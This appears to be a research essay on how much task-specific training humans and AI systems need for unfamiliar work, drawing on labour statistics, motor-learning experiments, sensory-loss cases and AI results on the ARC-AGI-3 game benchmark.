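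Carpenters and electricians usually train through an apprenticeship. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a typical programme involves at least 144 hours of technical instruction and 2,000 hours of on-the-job training a year, for three to five years. *Apprenticeships 2022 Beyond Construction Trades* (2023) gives about four years as the usual length across all trades, with a range from under one year to six. At the Bureau's yearly figures, four years comes to 8,576 hours.

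Surgeons need the most training. Under its rules, the bureau counts up to six years of university study for a medical degree, and a surgical residency, the supervised hospital training that follows, adds about five. At 2,000 hours a year, eleven years is 22,000 hours, and the true figure is higher because residents work long weeks.

*The Physical Exertion Requirements of Unskilled Work* gives the number of cooks, and Vercillo and colleagues give the number of cleaners. The numbers of carpenters and electricians come from Singulariki, a website that lists apprenticeships alongside employment figures. The counts may come from slightly different years, and the figure of 50,000 surgeons is an assumed round number.

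| Occupation | Workers | Hours each | Total hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping cleaners | 723,430 | 167 | 121 |
| Fast-food cooks | 668,230 | 167 | 112 |
| Restaurant cooks | 1,452,130 | 500 | 726 |
| Carpenters | 697,740 | 8,576 | 5,984 |
| Electricians | 742,580 | 8,576 | 6,368 |
| Surgeons | 50,000 | 22,000 | 1,100 |

Dividing the total of 14.4 billion hours by 4.33 million workers gives a mean of about 3,300 hours, or 20 months of full-time work. The median is 500 hours. Cleaners and cooks make up two-thirds of these workers but account for less than 7% of the hours, while carpenters and electricians account for 86%. Whether people appear to learn jobs quickly therefore depends on which average is used.

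If cleaners and fast-food cooks needed a week of training instead of a month, the mean would fall by only about 40 hours. How apprenticeships are counted matters far more, because apprentices spend most of their time doing paid work. If only their 144 hours a year of technical instruction counted as training, carpenters and electricians would need 576 hours each and the mean would drop to about 670 hours.

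The mean also depends on which occupations are included. Adding warehouse packers would lower it, since 91.8% of hand packers needed a month or less of training in 2023. The share was 77.1% among drivers of light lorries.

### What a month of training includes

The official figures support the claim that adults can learn many kinds of physical work with little instruction, but they don't show people doing whole jobs with no task-specific data, because the training includes demonstrations and supervised practice. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ORS Occupational Profiles*, only 3.9% of housekeeping cleaners needed earlier work experience in 2024, but 99.3% needed on-the-job training.

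A job also consists of many tasks. Housekeeping, for example, includes making beds, restocking linen, vacuuming and cleaning bathrooms. If a month's training covered 40 tasks, each would take about four hours on average, and a new cleaner might need no instruction for some of them. Part of the month is probably also spent learning facts about the workplace, such as where the clean sheets are and how to report a broken lamp. The survey doesn't separate time spent learning these facts from time spent practising the movements.

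The second SVP level, which includes almost a third of the workforce, is also very wide. It covers both jobs that take five hours to learn and jobs that take four weeks, and that is a large difference when judging how much practice a robot should be allowed.

The official sources also differ on when training ends. The 2024 release refers to "basic performance", but the bureau's survey glossary refers to the time a typical worker needs to reach "average performance". A new packer might fill boxes correctly after two days but take months to match a coworker's speed. If employers have basic performance in mind when they answer, the official times will be shorter than the time a newcomer takes to become fully productive. An AGI that learned the job in the official training time might therefore still be slower at it than an experienced worker.

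Surveys of workers suggest that much of this instruction is informal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *65 percent of Americans born 1980–1984 received some form of training* uses interviews with about 9,000 people, covering the years from age 18 to 38. About a third of that generation reported no training in those two decades, but employers said in 2024 that 80.9% of workers needed on-the-job training. The two surveys define training differently, but another likely reason for the gap is that people don't think of a morning spent learning from a colleague as training.

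### Schooling, licences and custom

The SVP scale excludes everything a worker learned in high school or earlier. A person who starts as a cleaner at 18 already knows that wet floors are slippery, that glass breaks and that a full bucket is heavier than an empty one. Childhood is a form of pretraining that no labour statistic measures.

School doesn't account for all of this earlier learning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Minimum formal education* reports that 82% of construction labourers had no education requirement in 2025, and that 7.9% didn't need to be able to read. Those workers still have to judge whether a plank will bear their weight. Employers don't require them to have learned from books the things that let them start work quickly. This is a reason to doubt that a system trained mostly on text would pick up building work as fast as a labourer does.

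The upper end of the scale probably overstates how much learning some jobs need. The scale records what employers and licensing authorities require, and they may require a qualification for reasons other than skill. In 2022, 93.3% of workers in business and financial operations needed more than a year of preparation, compared with 57.5% in construction and extraction. This gap is unlikely to mean that office finance is harder to learn than building. More than two-thirds of the business and finance workers needed a bachelor's degree, which by itself puts a job above one year of preparation, even if the workers never use what they studied.

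The bureau's rules also treat a doctor's residency as time spent getting a licence. Residents learn a great deal, but the required length is the same for fast and slow learners.

An apprenticeship can last much longer than people need to learn the job. Singulariki lists a one-year apprenticeship for fast-food cooks, although nine in ten of these cooks have jobs that people can learn within a month. A capable apprentice may be ready well before a fixed-length programme ends.

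### Long practice in the skilled trades

In 2022, 49% of construction and extraction workers had no degree requirement and another 47.2% needed only a high school diploma, neither of which adds any time on the SVP scale. Yet more than half needed over a year of preparation, which credentials alone can't explain. The bureau says they get much of this preparation through apprenticeships, earlier jobs and on-the-job training. Most of it is therefore practice of the work itself, which is the strongest evidence in the official records for the view that skilled physical work needs a lot of task-specific data.

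Apprentices do useful work well before a four-year apprenticeship ends, however. The bureau's manual describes apprenticeships as taking people from "no-skills to full proficiency", a much higher standard than basic performance. Apprentices earn wages from the start and do real jobs under supervision. The manual classes a second-year apprentice as holding a job that needs one year of training, because the employer already wants that person's work.

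The length of an apprenticeship also reflects how much the trade covers. An electrician has to install, test and repair many kinds of equipment, in old buildings and new ones. A mistake can kill someone or start a fire, so close supervision makes sense even when the apprentice could probably manage alone. The records don't show how well a third-year apprentice does a kind of repair that nobody has demonstrated to them, which would be the most direct test of whether earlier practice carries over.

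Each new electrician has to repeat the training because one person can't copy another's skill. Robots with identical bodies could share the same weights. If a developer spent 8,576 hours training one robot and copied the result to 10,000 others, the training time would average about 51 minutes per robot. A machine that learned no faster than a human apprentice could then quite easily meet the "affordably" part of Schukraft and Favaloro's definition of AGI. Copying would not help it meet ARC Prize's definition, which depends on learning efficiency.

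## How people learn unfamiliar physical skills: experiments and case reports

Official records show how long people train for a job, but not how much they already knew when they started. Experiments can separate training from prior knowledge, because the experimenter decides what people practise beforehand. Most of these experiments use small tasks, such as steering a cursor to a target, so they show more about how skill carries over from one task to another than about how people learn a trade.

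### How errors fall with practice

Psychologists often describe improvement with the power law of practice. The error on attempt number *x* is roughly

Error = a · xᵇ

where *a* is the error on the first attempt and *b* is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. If *b* is −0.5, a learner has to make four times as many attempts to halve the error, whether that means going from 4 attempts to 16 or from 4,000 to 16,000. A curve of this shape would explain why new packers become useful long before they reach full speed.

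Senna, Piller and colleagues (2022), in *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts*, fitted this formula to the errors people made when pointing at a target through prism goggles, which shifted their view about 11 degrees to the right. The participants could see only their fingertip, and only at the end of each movement. For 20 sighted people, *b* was −0.49, so their error on the fitted curve halved by about the fourth attempt. For another 20 whose view the researchers had blurred, *b* was −0.27, and the error halved by about the thirteenth attempt.

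A third group was 20 Ethiopian children and adolescents who were born with dense cataracts and had them removed between ages 5 and 19. Their *b* was −0.09, so they would need about 2,200 attempts to halve the error if the curve continued that far. Before putting on the goggles, they pointed about as accurately as the others on average, though less consistently, but they lacked the ability to adjust quickly when something changed.

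The children's ability to adjust improved with time after the operation and matched that of the blurred-vision group after about two years, although this estimate is uncertain because individuals varied so much. The quick adjustment that looks innate in sighted adults therefore seems to depend partly on years of using eyes and hands together. Early blindness may also have altered how the children's visual system developed, so lack of practice isn't the only possible explanation.

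Smooth curves like these describe groups better than individuals. Bond and Taylor (2017) avoided fitting such a curve to their data in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, partly because people trying out strategies don't improve steadily.

### Practice on varied tasks

People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they learned it the first time, an effect called savings. In structure learning, practice on varied tasks helps people learn a related task faster, even if they have never done it before. Structure learning is more relevant to unseen tasks, because savings require earlier practice of the same task.

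In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009) looked for structural learning by rotating a cursor's motion relative to the hand, so that a participant who reached straight ahead might see the cursor move 40 degrees to the left. One group made 800 reaches while the angle changed at random every eight reaches, between 90 degrees left and 90 degrees right. The angles averaged about zero, so participants could not have benefited from learning only the average. The group then faced a fixed 60-degree rotation and, over the first ten attempts, made smaller errors than people who had practised with a normal cursor.

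Another group encountered 60-degree rotations just as often during practice, but mixed with distortions that also stretched and skewed the movement. They did little better than people with no such practice, and their opening movements improved even more slowly. So the benefit came from learning what kind of change to expect, rather than merely from having encountered the angle before.

Learned expectations can also mislead people. In a three-dimensional version, people who had practised with horizontal rotations made some sideways corrections when they were then given a vertical one.

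Some of the gain could still have been savings, because the 60-degree test fell inside the range that Braun and colleagues' participants had practised. Bond and Taylor ruled this out by excluding every practice angle within 10 degrees of the test, in either direction. In their first experiment, 20 of the 40 participants practised with varied rotations for 304 reaches. Everyone then made 40 reaches with a normal cursor before the 60-degree rotation began. Over the first eight attempts, the people with varied practice corrected by an average of 50 degrees if they had to announce their aim before each reach, and 39 degrees if they did not. The averages for those without varied practice were 7 and 13 degrees, respectively.

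A second experiment, with 42 people, compared kinds of practice. People who had practised with varied rotations corrected by 43 degrees on average. Those who had practised with a cursor that moved too far or not far enough corrected by 10 degrees, no better than the 15 degrees of people who had practised with a normal cursor.

The announcements also showed that the improvement came from deliberate aiming. Participants with varied practice aimed about 52 degrees to one side, slightly more than their whole correction of 50 degrees, so unconscious adjustment contributed nothing. Practice had apparently taught them that if the cursor veers one way, they should aim the other way. An instructor could presumably have explained that rule in a minute or shown it in a single demonstration, although Bond and Taylor didn't test this. When practice teaches such a rule, a learner who can follow instructions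 may not need the practice.

Some motor learning is harder to put into words. When Senna and colleagues' sighted participants took off the prism goggles, they unintentionally pointed about 4.5 degrees too far in the opposite direction. Telling them about the goggles would probably not have produced that adjustment.

The novelty in all these experiments was very mild. Everyone could already make the reaches, and only the link between hand and cursor changed, much as it does with an unfamiliar tool. *Structure learning in action* describes an experiment with the whole body. People learned a new walk around obstacles more quickly if they had worn a variety of distorting lenses while walking on a treadmill, but wearing the lenses during a balancing task did not help. Like Baxter's mathematical learner, people benefited from varied practice only when the new task was of the same general kind.

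### What players know before a game starts

In the cursor experiments, participants gain the useful experience in the laboratory. Removing experience that people already have is harder, but Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, found a way to make it useless. They built a game in which a character has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink monster. Then they redrew the game in various ways without changing the shortest route. Each version had 120 players, who were told only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

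| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with patterns like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Patterned space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
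| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. But specific knowledge, such as what keys are for, mattered less than general assumptions. Players were slowest when they couldn't assume that objects that stand out are worth visiting, or that objects that look alike behave alike. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys increased the time to finish the game to only about three minutes.

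The 20-minute figure is less reliable than the others. Many people gave up on that version, and the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep players from quitting. The average therefore comes from unusually persistent players, many of whom said they could finish only by memorising the route.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program that started with no knowledge of the world. The full game was too hard for it, so they compared it with people on a smaller one. People finished in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when they couldn't recognise the pictures. The program took about 4 million in both versions. In further versions, hiding what objects were or where they were made no significant difference to the program, but it took almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. This suggests that the redrawn games slowed people down by hiding familiar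 cues rather than by being harder to look at.

But visual cues don't account for the whole gap. At the players' usual rate of about 3,200 key presses a minute, 20 minutes comes to 64,000 presses, still about 60 times fewer than the program needed for an easier game. Part of the remaining difference must come from knowledge that the redrawing left intact, such as that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. We can't tell from this experiment how much is due to a better way of learning. The program also dates from 2017, and the best AI systems now beat the human baseline in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

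Familiar assumptions can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as they did.

### Sight and touch

Dubey and colleagues point out that the assumptions their players relied on most are also the ones infants show earliest. Babies have some notion of an object by two months, but cannot tell a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months. An ability that appears early could be inborn or quickly learned, and cases of people who gain or lose a sense later in life help to show which.

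In 1688 William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a person born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch could also do so by sight as soon as they were able to see. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested a version of this question with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, within two days of operations that gave them sight. The patients examined one object and then picked the same object from a pair. They were right 98% of the time using only touch and 92% using only sight. When they felt the first object and had to find it by sight, they were right 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

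The researchers later retested three of the patients with new shapes, one of them after only five days. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports that the patients then recognised about 80% of the objects they had touched. Nobody had trained them to match shapes. A short period of ordinary life with both senses was enough, a small but clear example of general experience replacing task-specific data.

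*Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* discusses the objection that the patients in the experiment might have matched one sight with another by simple features, such as the number of lines, without yet seeing solid shapes. In that case, they had to learn to see shapes before they could connect them with touch. On either interpretation, they needed some visual experience.

Other abilities need less visual experience. In *Active Vision in Sight Recovery Individuals*, Ossandón, Zerr and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of ten people who had gained sight late, and found that they explored pictures in the usual patterns despite severe remaining impairments. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2025) tested people through touch and found that those born blind also develop a sensitivity to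 regular shapes such as squares. So some of the prior that people bring to a new task comes from evolution or the other senses, and some has to come from seeing.

### Ian Waterman

Ian Waterman fell ill at 19 and lost all sense of touch below the neck, along with proprioception, the sense of limb position and movement. He could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves that drive his muscles were unharmed. He knew what walking was and had done it since infancy, yet he couldn't even sit up in bed. He spent 17 months in rehabilitation, according to *Movement without touch* (Oxford University Press, 2016) by his long-time collaborator Jonathan Cole.

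He learned to move again by watching his limbs and thinking about each action. Radiolab (2010) broadcast his account of breaking every movement into parts and putting them back together. The new skill never became automatic. Decades later, according to Cole, a head cold or a light going out was still enough to take away the control he had regained.

Waterman's case illustrates the hardest grade of novelty, a new body. His goals and muscles were unchanged, and he had all the general knowledge an adult could need, but his movements no longer produced the sensations he had learned to rely on. No instruction could have replaced his months of practice. An AI system that understood a job perfectly might have similar trouble in a body whose sensors it had never used, although a robot's sensors wouldn't necessarily fail as Waterman's nerves did.

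Waterman walked unaided for years, which shows that a person can walk without feeling their legs, but one case can't show how many other people could do the same. Miall, Kitchen and colleagues (2018), in *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, tested him alongside two women with similar losses, neither of whom ever walked unaided again. One gave up on walking because it took so much effort, and found more freedom in a wheelchair. She had also lost the feeling in her neck muscles, which Waterman kept. He too now uses a wheelchair for anything beyond a few metres. Cole told Radiolab that he knew of about six such people in the world, too few to say what is typical.

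Miall and colleagues asked three people to reach for a target while holding the handle of a robot arm. The arm pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. The three couldn't feel the push in their arms, but they all corrected their errors from one attempt to the next by watching a cursor. With the cursor visible, they could also name the direction of the push as accurately as other people could. Without it, they noticed only stronger pushes. Sight can therefore replace touch for learning about some new forces, at least in a reach of 20 centimetres. The experiment didn't test whether it could also do so in a task like holding a rubber washer that slips between wet fingers.

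All three had grown up with a normal sense of touch. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021), in *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control*, therefore compared Waterman with a woman who was born without touch or proprioception. *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception*, which draws on the same two people, suggests that she controls her movements by sight more automatically than he does, perhaps because her brain developed around sight from the start. That explanation is speculative, but if it is right, learning to control a body depends on when the learner starts as well as on how much they practise. Her automatic control doesn't seem to give her an accurate idea of her body's size and shape.

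### A human mind in a robot's body

Teleoperation can show whether a robot's difficulties come from its body or its control system. If a person can do a job by steering the robot from a distance, the robot's body is good enough, and an AI system that fails at the same job in the same body must be failing for some other reason.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an AGI could learn to use unfamiliar robots quickly because people can. He says that adults can get all sorts of things done with cheap, makeshift remote-controlled robots after a few hours' practice, and by AGI he means AI that can do the kinds of things ambitious adults do. His conclusion about AGI follows from that definition, but he gives no measurements to support the claim about people. If that claim is true, it shows that a mind with enough general knowledge can get used to a new body in hours, but not how anyone could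 build such a mind. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI than today's language models, and his argument doesn't depend on them.

The demonstrations that developers use to train robots give him some support. In each successful recording made by teleoperation, a human mind completes a task using a robot's body. Operators often work largely by sight, as Waterman does, because many systems don't provide touch feedback from the gripper. The recordings are not a fair sample, though, since researchers choose tasks they expect the robot to manage.

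By contrast, Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the forecast *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued in a separate online exchange that existing robot bodies couldn't do most human jobs even with a human-level AGI in control. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and are full of sensors. As evidence, he pointed to how rare teleoperated robots are. He said nobody is hiring people to steer them, though plenty would gladly do it for a dollar an hour.

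They could be rare for other reasons, most obviously cost. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and lasts for 10,000 hours of work, which adds $5 an hour to the operator's $1. If the operator works through the robot at a third of normal speed, work that normally takes an hour costs $18. A company might reasonably refuse to pay that even if the robot could do every part of the job. Delays on the line and worries about accidents would put off others.

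Sanders may well be right that present robot bodies would limit what an AGI could do, but that doesn't show that it would need task-specific data. If a capable adult can't repair a tap by controlling a particular robot because its fingers are too clumsy, four hundred recordings of tap repairs won't improve the fingers. Neither Sanders nor Byrnes says that the mind in control would need examples of each job. Researchers could measure how much practice a mind needs with an unfamiliar body by giving people new to the robot a job they already do well by hand and counting the hours until they can do it through the robot.

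### Is a lifetime of experience pretraining?

Someone new to operating a robot, playing a game or practising a trade brings decades of experience, and people disagree about whether to count it as part of their training. An essay on the website LessWrong, to which Byrnes replied at length, argues that most comparisons between people and machines are unfair because they leave this experience out. It describes a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run." Dubey and colleagues' experiment is one of the essay's main pieces of evidence.

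The essay also estimates how much data that childhood contains. It assumes that the two eyes together send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second, which comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the roughly 200 million seconds a child has been awake by age 12. The text used to train a leading language model amounts to about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits after allowing for its predictability, or about a fifteenth as much. By this count a child learns from a lot of data, even though a 12-year-old has heard only about 100 million words and a language model trains on tens of trillions.

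Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a driverless car's entire training, but he doubts that the quantity of sensory data explains human ability. He roughly estimates that more than 99% of the information reaching the brain is visual, yet he says people born blind are about as capable as everyone else, except at tasks that directly require sight. He says the same of deafblind people.

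This is a good objection if Byrnes's percentage is right. Removing 99% of the child's data would leave about a seventh as much as the language model gets. But by the essay's guess, hearing, touch and the other senses together supply about as much information as sight, so a blind child would lose only half. Byrnes says that he didn't check his figure and that how to calculate it is controversial. The example of blind people still shows that counting bits is a poor way to measure experience. A blind child spends years handling things, dropping them and finding out what happens, and a few seconds of that may teach more about a stuck lid than hours of looking at it.

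Evolution could also have supplied some of what people know, but genes can directly specify only so much. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. That space could hold a good learning method and some broad expectations about objects, but hardly detailed knowledge of nuts and valves.

Byrnes has a stronger argument, which grants that childhood experience counts. Suppose a developer gave an existing general-purpose learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, along with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no known program would then drive like a person. If one could, somebody would already have done this, because it would be much easier than what driverless-car companies do. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but thinks size is a large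 part of the problem, because a sufficiently big model wouldn't fit in a car's computer. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Even if he is right, Byrnes's challenge stands, because two years of driving is task-specific data, and far more of it than a teenager gets.

Counting childhood as pretraining weakens the popular claim that people can learn from a few examples starting from nothing. Senna and colleagues' study shows how slowly children can make a basic adjustment without the usual background. But counting childhood this way doesn't weaken the claim that people can do unseen tasks, because a childhood contains hardly any data specific to a task like changing a tap washer. If anything, it supports the idea that broad experience can take the place of examples.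 The disagreement is then about which experience a machine would need and whether its learning method could use that experience as well as people do.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing needed to run a brain from birth to the age of 30. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, the total was 10²⁴ operations, which would have cost about $10 million at 2019 prices. She gave this approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast of transformative AI, partly because companies could already have paid for training on roughly that scale and nobody had produced such a system. She also multiplied the figure by about 1,000 to allow for machines being less efficient than brains, partly because many AI models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes answers that a machine with a learning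 method like the brain's should need about as much data as a brain does. This would be true almost by definition, but nobody yet knows what that method is.

He also expects that a machine could get most of its experience from videos, books and virtual reality, with a little handling of real objects at the very end. As an example, he says that people adapt very quickly to virtual reality after a lifetime in the real world. But moving from virtual reality to the real world may be harder. Someone who puts on a headset can ignore the weight, friction and resistance that are mostly missing there, whereas a machine that moved from virtual worlds to a real kitchen would have to learn about those forces for the first time.

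## AI systems in unfamiliar games and puzzles

Simple computer games don't involve weight or friction, so they can test whether an AI system can work out a new task without also having to control a body. The most useful current evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The best AI systems scored below 1% at release. By November, the leading models of three companies were scoring above 97%.

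### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any square. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts. The only instructions are that this is a game and that the goal is to win, so the player has to find out what the keys do, what the shapes are and what counts as winning.

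Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that a player can sometimes pass it by luck. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

The designers tried to make general knowledge of the world useless, except for a few basic assumptions: objects persist and can collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things may fall or bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". In these games, Dubey and colleagues' players could not have used their knowledge of what keys and doors are for, but could still have used the broader assumptions that helped them most.

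*ARC-AGI-3* gives the scoring rule. For each level that a system completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took. If people need 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The score for a level can't exceed 115%, which limits the value of a lucky shortcut. Later levels count for more, so in a nine-level game, a player who completes only the first four can score at most 22%. Time spent thinking costs nothing.

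ARC Prize set the human baseline by paying nearly 500 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco. In 90-minute sessions, they had one attempt at each game and earned an extra $5 for each one they finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. In the 25 games that anyone can play online, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games. A system that scores close to 100% therefore does much better than a typical member of the public.

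### From below 1% to nearly 100%

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 unpublished games. The score depended heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. With those features and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

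The leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they won.

The table shows the pace of progress. The earlier scores come from ARC Prize, including its page on Claude Opus 5 (2026), and most of the later ones come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's competition, gives the standard-harness scores for the last three models.

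| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose very quickly, from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. Headlines about a jump from 8% to nearly 100% in that time compare a score from one column with a score from the other.

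Smaller and cheaper models have not kept up. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, so not all current language models share the leading models' ability to learn these games.

### Learning the rules of one game

ARC Prize describes how Astra played tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. Nine of the 13 people who tried it finished all nine levels. For this run, Astra used a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs.

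Astra started by working out how to move around and wrote a program to find routes through the maze. When it met guards, it wrote a second program with rules for combat, and later a third to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth compared predictions with what appeared on the screen. At each stage, Astra added the new rules to what it had already worked out.

This is planning with a world model, except that Astra built the model during the game and could reuse the rules for guards on each new level. The fourth program also let Astra catch a mistaken rule before it ruined a long plan.

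Astra did something similar without programming tools, by writing itself notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a game with parts that turn and change length, one note was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note listed which squares to click to turn or lengthen each part. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had already put games into algebraic form in July.

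Tu93 is a good illustration, but it is weak evidence about unseen tasks because it is one of the 25 public games. ARC Prize has published step-by-step recordings of people playing it, and Astra's training data could have included some. The 55 unpublished games are better evidence. They are harder than the public games, and ARC Prize designed them to have little in common with the public ones.

### Why memory changes the score

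In the spring, ARC Prize analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that three recurring errors explained why both models scored below 1%. After reading ARC Prize's analysis, OpenAI looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and found that the harness caused much of the confusion.

The model reasons privately before each move, but the standard harness deleted that reasoning afterward. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, the record could hold only about 42 screens.

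OpenAI changed two settings to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and to summarize old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

Astra's results follow the same pattern. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored 96.7% even on the lowest reasoning setting. The standard harness seems to have limited Astra mainly by restricting what it could remember.

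Both settings let the model keep what it has learned by playing, as a person does without trying, but give it no other information about a game. The higher scores are therefore more relevant to whether a system needs task-specific data in advance. The lower scores matter because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down.

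Some harnesses give the model extra help. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one other game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score stayed at 0%. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited some games and not others, so people had done part of the work. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark, as this one was, but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

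Schema is harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached about 99% on the public games this way, without any change to their weights. That score slightly overstates how well the method works, because Zeng and colleagues reran the games where the first model had done badly with the stronger model and kept the better result. Their instructions don't mention any particular game, but "work like a physicist" is good advice for this kind of game, and the models hadn't taken that approach on their own. Two months later, Astra did much the same without being told to.

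Smaller systems can also score well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card with no internet access and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests its guesses with short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, though one of his entries switched after six hours to weights he had trained further beforehand.

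### Combining known operations

The leading companies don't publish their training data, so recordings of games can't show exactly what a model was trained on. Researchers get around this by training small models themselves and leaving chosen combinations of familiar operations out of the training data.

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included most verbs in many kinds of phrases, but "jump" only on its own. The best network got about 1% of test phrases such as "jump twice" right. It had learned what "twice" does to "walk" and "run", but not to verbs in general. The networks also did badly on commands that required longer action sequences than those in training.

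Two later changes overcame much of the problem. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a large language model 14 examples and prompted it to break each command into parts. It got more than 99% of the long commands right. In 2023, Lake and Baroni returned to a small network but trained it on many tiny invented languages. The meanings of the words changed from one language to the next, while the ways of combining them stayed the same. This network handled "jump" almost perfectly but still failed on longer sequences.

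Ordinary training alone can still fail to prepare a model for new combinations of operations it has practised. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on pairs of simple operations on letters, such as shifting each one along the alphabet. They left out one pair, and the model almost never got it right, although it had practised the operations in that pair as parts of other pairs.

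In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a language model to combine functions it had learned separately. They invented functions that rearrange text, gave them meaningless names and taught them to the model one at a time. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The model didn't learn to chain functions when it was rewarded only on single ones, but rewarding it on pairs improved its results on pairs it had never practised and on longer chains, although its success rate fell as the chains grew. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect.

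A system therefore has to learn how to combine steps as well as the steps themselves. It can learn this by practising only some combinations, which matters because there are far too many to practise them all.

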